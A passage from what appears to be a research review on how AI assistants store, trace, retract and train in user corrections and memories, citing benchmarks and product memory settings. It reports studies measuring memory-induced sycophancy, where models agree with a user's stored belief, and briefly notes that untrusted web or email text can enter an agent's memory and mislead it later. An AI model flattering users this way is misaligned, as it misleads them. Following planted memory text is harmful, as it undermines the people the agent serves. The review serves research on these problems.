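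Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. That fits the comparison between weak and strong models, but not the four models in the table, which applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate while their rates for unsuitable ones differed by up to 45 points. The instruction also reduced the use of unsuitable preferences far more than the use of suitable ones. A model can therefore apply fewer unsuitable preferences without losing much of its ability to apply suitable ones.

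Extra reasoning helped only when the models also had the instruction. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B then did better than the ordinary version on both measures. Without the instruction, the reasoning versions of two models applied more preferences of both kinds. The models were especially likely to use emojis and nicknames where they did not belong, perhaps because they treated these preferences as simple commands.

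*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that, in one of its tests, more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. It suggests that these models respond more strongly to everything in their context. In one example, a user wants a gift for a cat, and stored preferences make words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, which shifts the answer toward party ideas. *BenchPreS* does not show such a simple trend, since GPT-5.2 overreached less than most of the other models.

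### Leakage and flattery

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways in which stored memories can distort an answer. In leakage, a memory from one area of a user's life affects an answer about another area where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user on a question that should have the same answer for everyone. A third set of requests required the model to use a memory, so a model could not do well by ignoring all memories.

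The median failure rate across 18 models was 53 percent for leakage and 97.8 percent for sycophancy. A program had searched for memories and questions that provoked failures, and one bad answer in three counted as a failure, so these figures don't estimate everyday failure rates. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. When the researchers swapped memories at random between test cases, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so most of it came from the particular memories rather than a general tendency to bring up personal details.

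GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage (4 percent) and sycophancy (59 percent), but it failed on 23 percent of the requests that needed a memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only 2 percent of those requests, but its failure rates were 18 percent for leakage and 87.5 percent for sycophancy.

The researchers also tried controlling which memories reached the model. With no similarity threshold, the average failure rates were 50 percent for leakage, 88 percent for sycophancy and 20 percent for requests that needed a memory. Requiring a cosine similarity of 0.6 lowered leakage to 0 percent and sycophancy to 14 percent, mainly because the search now retrieved almost no memories. Failures on requests that needed a memory therefore rose to 97 percent. The trade-off was milder when a second model chose the memories. Leakage fell from 50 to 31 percent, and failures on requests that needed a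 memory rose from 19 to 27 percent.

This second filter hardly changed sycophancy, probably because the user's stored belief is often about the same topic as the question. Such a belief can be relevant without being true, and a mistaken correction can be relevant in the same way.

Instructions can address this more directly. The researchers used GEPA to write a prompt instructing models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. This prompt balanced the three kinds of failure better than one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the judges' scoring rules.

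People may also differ in when they want a model to use what it remembers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore has users choose between answers that use the same memories in different ways, and infers from their choices when they want a memory used.

### The consequences of a changed fact

A correction to a fact also applies to whatever follows from that fact. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "The northern office is in York now, not Leeds," and later asks which train station is closest to where Maria works. To answer, the assistant has to use the facts that Maria works at the northern office and that the office is in York, then find the station closest to it. The office and the two cities are not in the question, so a search for relevant corrections based on its wording could easily miss this one.

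MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether a correction carries over to questions that depend on a chain of facts. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The object of one fact is the subject of the next, so changing one object can change every later step and the final answer.

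Recent studies of edited facts measure several kinds of reach separately. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), which edits a model's weights, scores rephrased questions about the changed fact, questions about facts that should stay the same, and two-step questions that depend on the change. These correspond roughly to the paraphrase, the unrelated case and the implied case in the email example. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) makes the facts a question needs harder to find by adding up to two irrelevant facts for each one.

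*EngramEdit* (2026) reports a large improvement when the model reasons in steps. The method stores changed facts in a separate memory as embeddings, which people cannot read as text. The researchers applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases. When the model answered directly, it was about as accurate as a fine-tuned model. When it reasoned first, it was nearly three times as accurate as the strongest competing method, and the advantage held for chains of up to four facts.

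The likely reason is that each intermediate step can mention a changed fact and so activate the updated entry. A system with a text memory could use the same principle by searching the memory again as the model works. Once the assistant has written that Maria works at the northern office, a search for that office should find the correction about York.

Some MQuAKE cases contain edits that contradict one another. If a system loads every edit at once, some questions may have no consistent answer, so its score can understate how well it reasons from a changed fact. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses a cleaned set of 2,002 cases that excludes the contradictory ones.

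### Prompts fitted to a sample of failures

A prompt optimizer works from a limited set of failures, and the rules it writes may not hold for other cases. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on versions with five and seven. Their example of a broad rule for counting objects is to list every item before counting, which helps with almost any input. They also give an example of a narrow rule, which is to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits.

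TextGrad lengthened the prompt from 41 to 351 tokens over 12 rounds, while average accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0 to 39.8 percent. On new three-object puzzles, which were like the original ones, its prompts raised accuracy from 91.0 to 92.2 percent on one task and from 84.5 to 89.8 percent on the other. A developer who tested only on three-object puzzles would have missed the drop on the larger ones.

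Phi-3.5 Mini scored lower with TextGrad's prompts than with the unoptimized prompt on five of six new test sets, and it scored lower on all six with prompts from another optimizer, REVOLVE.

TextReg tries to prevent this by discarding criticism that concerns only one case and giving more weight to lessons that recur. It also checks each new prompt for added length and narrower rules. If it finds either, it has the optimizer write a shorter or more general version that still makes the necessary correction. The resulting prompts averaged 160 tokens and scored 47.0 percent on the seven-object puzzles. REVOLVE's prompts were even shorter, at 131 tokens, but scored only 43.9 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. On the three-object puzzles, TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad. With a stronger model, its lead over TextGrad on the larger puzzles was also smaller,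 at 1.0 to 2.2 points.

Users sometimes want a narrow rule. TextReg would probably discard the rule about tomatoes as too narrow, even if someone had asked for tomatoes to count as vegetables. That correction belongs in a rule with a clear condition or in a correction memory, where it can stay narrow.

An edited prompt can break answers that used to be right, even when average accuracy on new cases rises. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted these changes separately. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two older, smaller models and compared the answers to each test item before and after the rewrite. The table shows five of their nine comparisons. Hearsay is a legal classification task, and the MMLU items are exam questions from six subjects.

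| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 69.4% | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 71.4% | 73.5% | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 75.1% | 77.2% | 31 | 23 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 42.9% | 66.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | 44.7% | 71.1% | 10 | 0 |

After the edit, GPT-4o mini's average on MMLU rose by only 2 points, but 54 of its 393 answers changed between right and wrong, including 23 that became wrong. Some changes of this kind are random. In one check, rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 IFBench items changed one result, while an edited prompt in a related run changed ten. The test sets were small and the researchers ran each optimization only once, so the counts could easily differ in another run.

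The gains also shrank on new cases. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on unseen ones. On the hearsay task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 68 to 80 percent on the cases used to choose the prompt but fell on unseen ones. In a separate check with an earlier version of the optimizer, hearsay accuracy was 95.3 percent when the optimizer received the test cases as feedback and 73.4 percent when it did not.

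Mitra and Mahmud also told the optimizer which answers its last edit had repaired or broken. In a small experiment on the hearsay task, this reduced the number of changed results per round from 5.2 to 3.1 on the 25 training cases. Accuracy on unseen cases fell by more than 5 points with or without the extra information.

### Lessons that do not suit another model

A lesson can fit the task and still not fit the model that reads it. Tablan and colleagues found that two models could benefit from each other's rules, which named the exact actions to take, but Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, found cases where a borrowed memory did harm. They gave a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights lessons from its own attempts or from those of a larger model in the same family:

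| Lessons given to the 7B model | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 85.4% | 47.9% | 42.7% |
| From its own attempts | 60.0% | 86.2% | 50.2% | 42.7% |
| From the 32B model's attempts | 50.6% | 86.6% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| From comparing both models' attempts | 67.0% | 87.4% | 57.6% | 74.4% |

The larger model's lessons lowered the smaller model's score by 8.6 points on HumanEval, a programming test. With those lessons, the smaller model also solved eight fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. That drop could be due to chance, but lessons from the smaller model's own attempts had raised its MATH500 score by almost 8 points.

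Chang and colleagues suggest that lessons mix knowledge of the task with one model's way of reasoning. A method that works for a large model may be too difficult for a small one.

MemCollab has a 7B and a 32B model attempt the same task, compares the preferred attempt, usually a correct one, with the other, and records lessons about what to do and what to avoid. For a new task, it retrieves only lessons for the same task type that came from comparisons involving the current model. The method raised the 7B model's scores on all four tests and the 32B model's score on MATH500 from 63.8 to 73.8 percent.

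The 7B model did almost as well on HumanEval without the second model, scoring 73.3 percent when its lessons came from comparing several of its own attempts. On MATH500 the same method reached only 58.4 percent, so comparison with a different model made a large difference there.

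## Inspecting, tracing and revoking corrections

When a correction applies too widely, or does not suit the model that reads it, someone has to find it and then change or remove it. That person should be able to read the correction, trace who wrote it and when, show that it caused a given behavior, and remove it along with its effects. These are four separate tests, and the results depend on where the system keeps the correction:

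| Where the correction is | Reading it | Tracing its origin | Showing that it caused a behavior | Removing it and its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | Easy if it is plain text | Possible if the entry includes its source and date | Rerun the task without the entry | Delete the entry and whatever the system derived from it |
| Long optimized prompt | Easy to read, hard to interpret | Possible if the optimizer logs each edit and the failures behind it | Rerun without the passage, though passages can interact | Cut the passage or restore an older version, then retest |
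| Compiled check | Possible for the rule and for any ordinary code that tests it | Possible if the check links to the original correction | Look in the log for actions it blocked | Turn off both the check and the written rule |
| Fine-tuned model | Possible for the training examples, not for the weights | Possible if the developer logs the training data | Compare with a model trained without the example | Remove a whole adapter, or retrain without the example |

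A developer can't always tell what a correction does by reading it. An optimizer may spread one lesson over several passages, or write one passage in response to several complaints, so a developer who deletes a sentence can't be sure which corrections it removes. ACE partly avoids this problem by keeping separate items, each with its own identifier.

To inspect a compiled check, a person has to read both the rule and the code, because the two may not match, as with some of the scripts that Voria and colleagues wrote. But a check gives the most direct evidence that a correction changed what the agent did, since the program can log which action it blocked and why. The log doesn't cover cases where the agent read the rule and complied.

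### Showing that a lesson caused a behavior

To test a memory entry, a person can run the same task many times with the entry and many times without it. In the earlier notation, the entry's average effect is c₁ − c₀. Suppose an agent deletes its scratch files in 18 of 20 runs with the entry and in 6 of 20 without it. The effect is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, or 60 percentage points. Since the agent sometimes cleans up anyway, the entry did not cause every cleanup. If these rates are accurate, at least

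(c₁ − c₀) / c₁ = 0.60 / 0.90 = 2/3

of the cleanups happened because of it, though nobody can tell which ones.

Removing an entry shows whether its presence matters, but testing whether its content matters requires replacing it with something else of the same form. Zhao and colleagues did both, with 13 models in nine environments covering question answering, mathematics, household tasks and websites. They tested four memory systems. ExpeL collects its memory in advance, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank update theirs as they work, and G-Memory serves a team of agents. ReasoningBank stores only condensed lessons, while the other three also supply records of past attempts.

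One lesson advised the agent to look up the exact name when search results were ambiguous. The researchers altered lessons like this in four ways: they deleted everything but the heading, replaced some words with error markers, substituted irrelevant remarks, such as that art expresses human creativity, or filled the space with symbols. For the records, they removed the content, shuffled the steps or substituted records of unrelated tasks.

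Altering the records often made the agents complete far fewer tasks. With Qwen3 235B, G-Memory completed 78.4 percent of 134 household tasks, but 47.8 percent when the researchers replaced a set of reference records with irrelevant ones. When they filled the lessons with symbols, the agents still completed 77.6 percent, one task fewer. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in records the agents had collected themselves lowered the rate from 75.4 to 47.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in ExpeL, scored 53 on 100 HotpotQA questions with its lessons intact and between 47 and 56 with altered ones, a range that chance could explain.

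Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four groups of website tasks, but corrupting them, replacing them or filling them with symbols made little difference. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contained.

Agents may still be following their lessons despite these results. The published example of a corrupted lesson leaves most of the words intact, so a model could still follow it, though this does not apply to the irrelevant remarks or the symbols. The study also relies mainly on success rates, which can stay the same when a lesson changes what an agent does, if it helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

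In one of the study's cases, a lesson led the agent to a wrong answer. A user asked what refund to expect for a canceled order. The lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent didn't open them and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, the agent opened the details and found the right amount, $365.42.

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes for the weak dependence on lessons:

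- **The lessons are vague or do not fit the task.** The researchers sorted cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. For Qwen3 32B, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 62 to 79 percent of these cases, depending on the website. Other agents trusted outdated assumptions or stopped too early.
- **The model gives the lessons little weight.** The researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output by measuring how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. Lessons scored low in Qwen3 models of every size tested, records scored higher, and the current attempt dominated the later layers. However, the researchers measured this only at the agent's last step, so the method could miss a lesson that had shaped an earlier one.
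- **The model can do the task without help.** On two sets of 100 questions that require combining facts, Qwen3 32B scored 62 and 48 with its memory intact. With altered records or lessons it scored 63 to 65 on one set and 43 to 47 on the other, so even the records made little difference here.

Models wrote the lessons in this study, and many were general advice that a capable model may follow without being told, so c₀ is already high for those lessons. Human corrections usually have a lower c₀, so they can change behavior more. McMillan's arbitrary code comment is a clear case of an instruction causing a behavior, because Claude never added the comment unless instructed to.

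The findings are still a reason for caution with systems that rewrite what users tell them, because a specific correction may lose its effect when a model condenses it into general advice. A higher score after adding a memory does not show that any particular lesson works. Keeping the user's own words and a record of the mistake may help, but it creates more copies to find if the user takes the correction back.

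### Copies that survive deletion

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to forget a message containing a code. By then the system has extracted a fact from the message, written a summary and built a profile entry from the summary, all of which contain the code. The code may also remain in the search index and in the previous night's backup. In the paper's experiments, a small model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 of 35 cases.

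A correction can leave traces in a system's memory that may not resemble the original. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight, and the system records in the user's profile that they are careful with money. If the user later withdraws the instruction, that entry may still steer the assistant toward cheap hotels. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a profile claim can stay active after the system has removed the interaction behind it. According to the survey, how reliably memory systems pass deletions on to derived entries is still an open question.

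Merged lessons are harder to handle because one entry may draw on many corrections. A system could delete every entry that used the withdrawn one, but this removes far too much. If each summary draws on k messages, and users delete a random share p of all messages, the share of summaries affected is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each source has an independent 1 percent chance of being forgotten, a memory derived from 100 sources has a 63 percent chance of being erased. In *Forget the Lineage*, where a typical summary drew on more than 100 turns, forgetting 1 percent of the turns erased 74.8 percent of the derived memories. The paper's method computes each derived memory's encryption key from the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes everything derived from it unreadable. This includes leftover copies on disk, but also the other corrections in a merged lesson. To keep those corrections,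 a system would have to rewrite the lesson from the remaining sources, which it can do only if it has stored those sources.

A system can also infer deleted information from messages that never state it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, describe what a complete deletion requires. Let D be the messages that state a fact, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the smallest sets of other messages that together imply it. A set of deleted messages X removes the fact only if

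D ⊆ X, and X ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

The system has to delete every direct statement of the fact and at least one message from each combination that implies it. Suppose any two of messages a, b and c together imply the fact. Deleting only b leaves a and c, so the system has to delete two of the three.

MemCut contains 456 invented secrets spread through long conversations. The researchers measured how often a model could answer a question about a secret through the system's normal search, and how often it could answer when they gave it all the remaining relevant entries. The table shows the results for a simple store that keeps every message, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

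| What the system deleted | Answered through normal search | Answered from all remaining relevant entries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| Direct statements and the ten closest search results | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Direct statements and ten messages the model chose from 20 search results | 10.3% | 44.3% |

An assistant that no longer mentions a fact may still have enough information to infer it. Deleting ten messages would have been enough to remove each secret, since none required deleting more than five messages besides those that stated it directly, but the search often missed the messages that needed deleting. It did worst when the evidence linked different people or organizations, because those messages shared little wording with the request.

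The researchers designed the secrets so that several combinations of messages would reveal them, and ordinary facts may leave fewer clues. Still, the same mechanism could keep a withdrawn correction in effect. If a user cancels a rule to keep emails short but the store still holds 20 short emails, an agent that imitates past work may keep writing short ones.

Deleting a correction works, for practical purposes, if the behavior it caused stops, whereas any recovery of a deleted secret is a failure. A tester can compare the rate of the behavior after deletion with c₀, the rate in a system that never received the correction. If an agent wrote short emails 20 percent of the time before the rule, 90 percent with it and 50 percent after its deletion, 30 of the 70 percentage points the rule added remain.

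### Asking an assistant to forget

Many users will tell the assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, and a setup that kept the whole conversation in the context, on 135 such requests across 50 simulated histories. Each history also had a version without the requests, and a system got credit for forgetting information only if it could answer the question about it in that version. This kept a system that had never stored the information from appearing to forget it.

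To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information even under persistent questioning, keep unrelated facts, and still be able to learn similar new ones. The best combination, the LangMem system with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed on two of the 135 requests, and most combinations passed on none. The standard is strict, since losing one fact elsewhere in the same history counts as a failure, but the systems also did poorly on the individual requirements.

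Requests to forget something often didn't lead to a deletion. A simple store saved "forget this" as another message. SimpleMem had already compressed earlier turns into notes that it never edits. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 forgot the requested information only 8.5 percent of the time. LangMem did better, at 37.9 percent, but it answered only 20 percent of the questions about facts it should have kept. It had also deleted information the requests didn't mention, including a user's street address.

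Requests to replace a fact with a new value, which are the closest to an ordinary correction, worked much better. With GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 percent of the time. But the old value usually remained in the store, and no system resisted more than 30.5 percent of attempts to extract it. The test used synthetic conversations and did not cover deletion through a settings page, where a program can remove the selected entry directly.

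### What commercial assistants let users control

The main consumer assistants now have such pages. The table is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (updated around October 22, 2026), Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (undated, as it stood in late August 2026), and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers (updated on October 26, 2026). Some controls depend on the user's plan, region or settings.

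| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can see | A summary that may omit details, and sources for some answers | A list of topics to open and read, and links to past chats | A memory summary |
| What they can edit | The summary and saved memories | Each topic | The summary |
| What happens if they delete a chat | A saved memory made from it may remain | Memories made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers |
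| What else may remain | Logs of deleted saved memories, for up to 30 days | Past chats, which Claude can search on paid plans | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

All three let users read and change at least some of what the assistant remembers, but complete removal can take several steps. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps for it. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up. In March 2026, Google told users of its Personal Intelligence feature to delete every chat containing a remembered detail and disconnect the app it came from, because Gemini could otherwise find the detail again in whichever source remained.

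In Claude's previous memory system, which some Enterprise customers still had in August, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary within 24 hours. In the new system, the user has to delete the memories created from that conversation separately.

Tracing how a stored correction has changed is harder than reading it. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans. In Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off but not when members edit their memories, so it can't be used to find out who changed an entry or when.

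None of these products offers a way to test whether saved information affected an answer. OpenAI warns that the sources under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. According to Google's undated page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, the label showing that Gemini used saved information can appear by mistake. A user can get better evidence by asking the same question with personalization turned off, preferably several times.

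### Knowing where stored text came from

An agent also reads web pages, emails, tool results and messages from other agents, and text from any of these can end up in its memory. Some of it comes from people whose instructions the agent should not follow. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that misleading text can enter memory during one session and affect the agent much later. Checking only the current request would miss the problem.

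One safeguard is provenance, a record of an entry's source, its date and every change since. With this record, a system can treat a user's correction differently from advice on a web page. The system has to keep the record when it rewrites entries, because a model that summarizes a correction and a web page together could make the page's advice look like the user's. Reviewers can use provenance to see whom to ask about an entry, and which other entries to check when a source turns out to be unreliable, but it doesn't show that an entry is true.

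A system can also hold a proposed entry until a person or a separate check approves it. TellOnce's validation step and the screening in *Beyond Self-Reflection* are automatic versions of this review. Asking a person every time would be tiresome, so a deployer might require a person's approval only for entries that affect other users or allow actions such as payments and deletions.

When a bad entry gets through, version history lets someone see the text before and after the change and restore the earlier version. Restoring the entire memory to an earlier date would also discard every good correction made since then, so it is better to be able to reverse one change at a time. Ding and colleagues add that the system should link its external actions to the entries that led to them. If an agent sent emails because of a mistaken instruction, deleting the instruction does not unsend them, but someone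 can use a log of these links to find which recipients need a correction.

Keeping a history conflicts with complete deletion. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every revision for auditing but leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. Zep similarly marks old entries as invalid, which *Deep Research* (2025), another survey, calls non-destructive forgetting. Keeping old entries is useful when a team replaces a programming rule, because someone may need to know why last month's code looks different. It is unsuitable when a user wants a medical detail gone, so the system could then delete the content everywhere and keep only a note that it removed an entry on a certain date.

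Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that the research focused more on collecting and retrieving stored information than on controlling it, recovering from errors or deleting it. They call the ability to undo changes the rarest of all.

### Removing a correction from weights

A developer who trains corrections into the weights can still audit them by logging every training example with its author and date, as a memory system can. If the corrections are in a separate adapter, removing it restores the original model exactly, whereas deleting a written correction may leave traces in summaries and profiles. A developer who has merged the adapter into the model's weights needs a saved copy of the original weights or of the adapter to undo the change.

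If a developer trains an adapter on 500 corrections and later removes it to withdraw one, the other 499 are lost too. A separate adapter for each correction would avoid this, but the system would have to choose among hundreds of adapters for every request, which brings back the problem of retrieval. Using one adapter per customer or project is a compromise.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples while keeping the influence of the rest. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on data D, and let d be the example to remove. Ideally, unlearning turns A(D) into a model that behaves just like A(D \ {d}), the model that training would have produced without d. The most direct way to check this is to train A(D \ {d}) and compare it with the unlearned model, but a developer who has trained A(D \ {d}) can simply deploy it instead. Retraining may be the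 most sensible solution for a small adapter trained on short corrections, but it may be far too expensive for a large model.

Methods that need less compute are harder to verify. *Deep Research* describes fine-tuning a model on generated statements that contradict the unwanted facts. A tester may then get the new answer to every question tried, but can't tell from this whether the old answer is gone or only less likely, and other wordings might still bring it out. Zhang and colleagues also note in *MemCut* that the consequences of a fact can persist after a developer edits the fact in the weights.

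The equivalent comparison is easy to set up with a text memory because, unlike weights, it holds the correction as a separate entry that can be searched for and removed. A tester can copy the store, remove the entry and any text known to derive from it, and run the same frozen model on both versions. The tester may miss some derived text, but can search the remaining entries for it.

A developer can also suppress trained behavior with text. Xie and colleagues describe in-context unlearning, an earlier method that uses a prompt to make a model act as if it had never seen certain examples. The training remains in the weights, so the old behavior can return if the prompt is missing or the model fails to follow it.

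## Corrections kept as text compared with corrections trained into weights

Corrections in a model's weights are harder to inspect and remove than corrections kept as text, so training them in has to offer something in return. It can free the context from a growing list of instructions, and no summary can then drop them. Training in corrections that a system first held as text is called consolidation. In the earlier notation, where f is the frozen model and M(x) is the correction text supplied with an input x, the aim is a new model f′ that behaves without the text as the old one did with it:

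f′(x) ≈ f(x, M(x)).

Experiments disagree about how well this works, partly because they compare it with different ways of keeping text.

### Nightly training against repeated summaries

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, propose that an assistant keep the day's corrections in its context and train them into a personal adapter overnight. Their pipeline has three stages:

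1. **Reflect.** Claude Sonnet 4 goes through the conversations three times and lists the preferences, facts and corrections worth remembering. The system then merges the lists.
2. **Synthesize.** For each item, the same model writes 20 short exchanges that the user might have in future, with answers that already follow the correction. Each project yielded about 18,000 exchanges.
3. **Train.** The system fine-tunes an adapter on these exchanges, going through them eight times.

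The test used Qwen2.5, an older model with 7 billion weights, and ten simulated software conversations of at least 50,000 tokens each. In the compaction condition, a summary one sixth as long replaced each conversation, and a new conversation about the same project followed. After three such cycles, the model answered 1,146 questions about the original conversations. The model with the adapter answered the same questions with no context.

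| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections of past mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Third summary and latest conversation | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Trained adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Both conditions used the same conversations, questions and answering model, but they differed in preparation. The adapter was trained on a list of about 900 items per project, which a stronger model had extracted from the full transcripts. A system could instead save that list as text and search it for each question, but Dennis and colleagues did not test this. Their result therefore adds to the evidence that repeated summaries lose corrections, but it does not show that weights preserve them better than a correction memory would.

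The questions also mostly tested recall. An adapter that can state a user's rule about changing only the requested code may still break it during a long task, as other models failed to follow preferences they could recite. The training exchanges had the same short question-and-answer form as the test, which probably also helped the adapter.

One of the published example corrections wrongly states that the function hmac.new() does not exist in Python's standard library. The pipeline turned this into training exchanges, and the test counted the false statement as knowledge to retain. If the correction were kept in a text file, a programmer could remove the mistake by deleting one line.

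The adapter's accuracy stayed between 80 and 82 percent as the history grew. However, Dennis and colleagues trained a new adapter on the whole history so far at each stage, so the test does not show whether a series of nightly updates would erase older corrections. Retraining from scratch avoids that problem but takes longer as the history grows.

### Training against a searchable memory

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, made the missing comparison with retrieval. They used self-distillation to train an adapter for each of eight users in HaluMem, a benchmark of long conversation histories. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the user's recent memories in its context, and another copy, the student, does not. The student answers a question, and the teacher computes the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities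 toward the teacher's.

The same 9-billion-parameter model extracted the memories and answered the questions in every condition. The adapter answered 59.9 percent of the 1,438 questions correctly, compared with 47.8 percent for retrieval and 51.9 percent for a context containing all the extracted notes. Conventional fine-tuning on the same data reached 36.9 percent. The training method therefore made a larger difference than the choice between weights and text.

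The adapter was worse at recognizing when a question was about something the user had not mentioned. It responded correctly to such questions 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for retrieval. The adapter also gradually lost accuracy on older facts, while retrieval lost very little. Each question behind the overall scores was asked in the session that first made it answerable, so those scores favor the adapter. A correction meant to last for months might be safer as text.

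Combining the adapter with the text memory raised the overall score by 6.2 points over the adapter alone. A checker compared each of the adapter's answers with the memory, and the original model rewrote any answer the memory did not support. However, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 66.1 percent on questions that conflicted with a stored memory.

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, also found that text and weights complement each other, but text was much stronger. On one benchmark, a 4-billion-weight model scored 40.6 percent with text search, 22.0 percent with an adapter and 51.6 percent with both. On a second benchmark, adding the adapter to text search raised the score by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. A separate network converted each history into adapter weights in one pass. This is much faster than training an adapter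 for each user, but the adapter may store less detail.

### Drawing conclusions from a correction

A model that has learned that the northern office is now in York should also be able to answer correctly when asked which office is in York. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested inferences like this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its context or through fine-tuning. They scored the model by which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability.

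In one test, 3,600 training examples described fictional celebrities. Some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model then had to name the person from the description. It was almost always right when the examples were in its context but almost always wrong after being fine-tuned on them, because it tended to pick names that had come at the end of training examples.

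Another test used 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on the statements worked better than guessing, but putting them in the model's context worked much better. In a larger test with 110 linked categories, context had a smaller lead. The fine-tuned model could reverse some relations in that test, perhaps because other facts about the same categories pointed to the answer. When the model had learned only one fact about a category, neither method worked well.

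Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model draw the inferences first and then training on them as well. They used two kinds of added text:

- **From single sentences.** A model rephrased and reversed each statement. For example, "trillips are taller than zax" also became "zax are shorter than trillips".
- **From the whole collection.** With all the documents in its context, a model wrote out what one document implied in combination with the others.

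A model fine-tuned on the expanded data was nearly perfect on the celebrity test, and in many of the other tests it did better than a model given the original data in its context. The original data already implied the added statements, but ordinary fine-tuning had not enabled the model to use those implications. A developer who trains in the York correction should therefore include questions about the nearest station and who works in York. Dennis and colleagues wrote 20 exchanges with varied questions for each item, but the pipeline has no step for combining items.

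These tests used one old model family, and the results depend on model size. A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the information in its context than after fine-tuning on it. The comparison was also not quite equal. For the largest collections, the model received only an eighth of the material in its context because it performed worse with longer contexts.

When the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming formulas, a few examples worked better in the context than as fine-tuning data. As the researchers added more examples, only fine-tuning kept improving. Users usually make a correction once or twice, which favors keeping it in the context.

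### The same lessons in context and in weights

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior instead of recall. Small models played two puzzle games without being told the rules and received feedback in words, such as that a move had hit a wall. The models then wrote lessons from their games, and the researchers either put these lessons in the context or trained them into the weights through self-distillation.

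| Game and player | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3 4B, own lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3 1.7B, own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3 1.7B, lessons from the 4B model | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |

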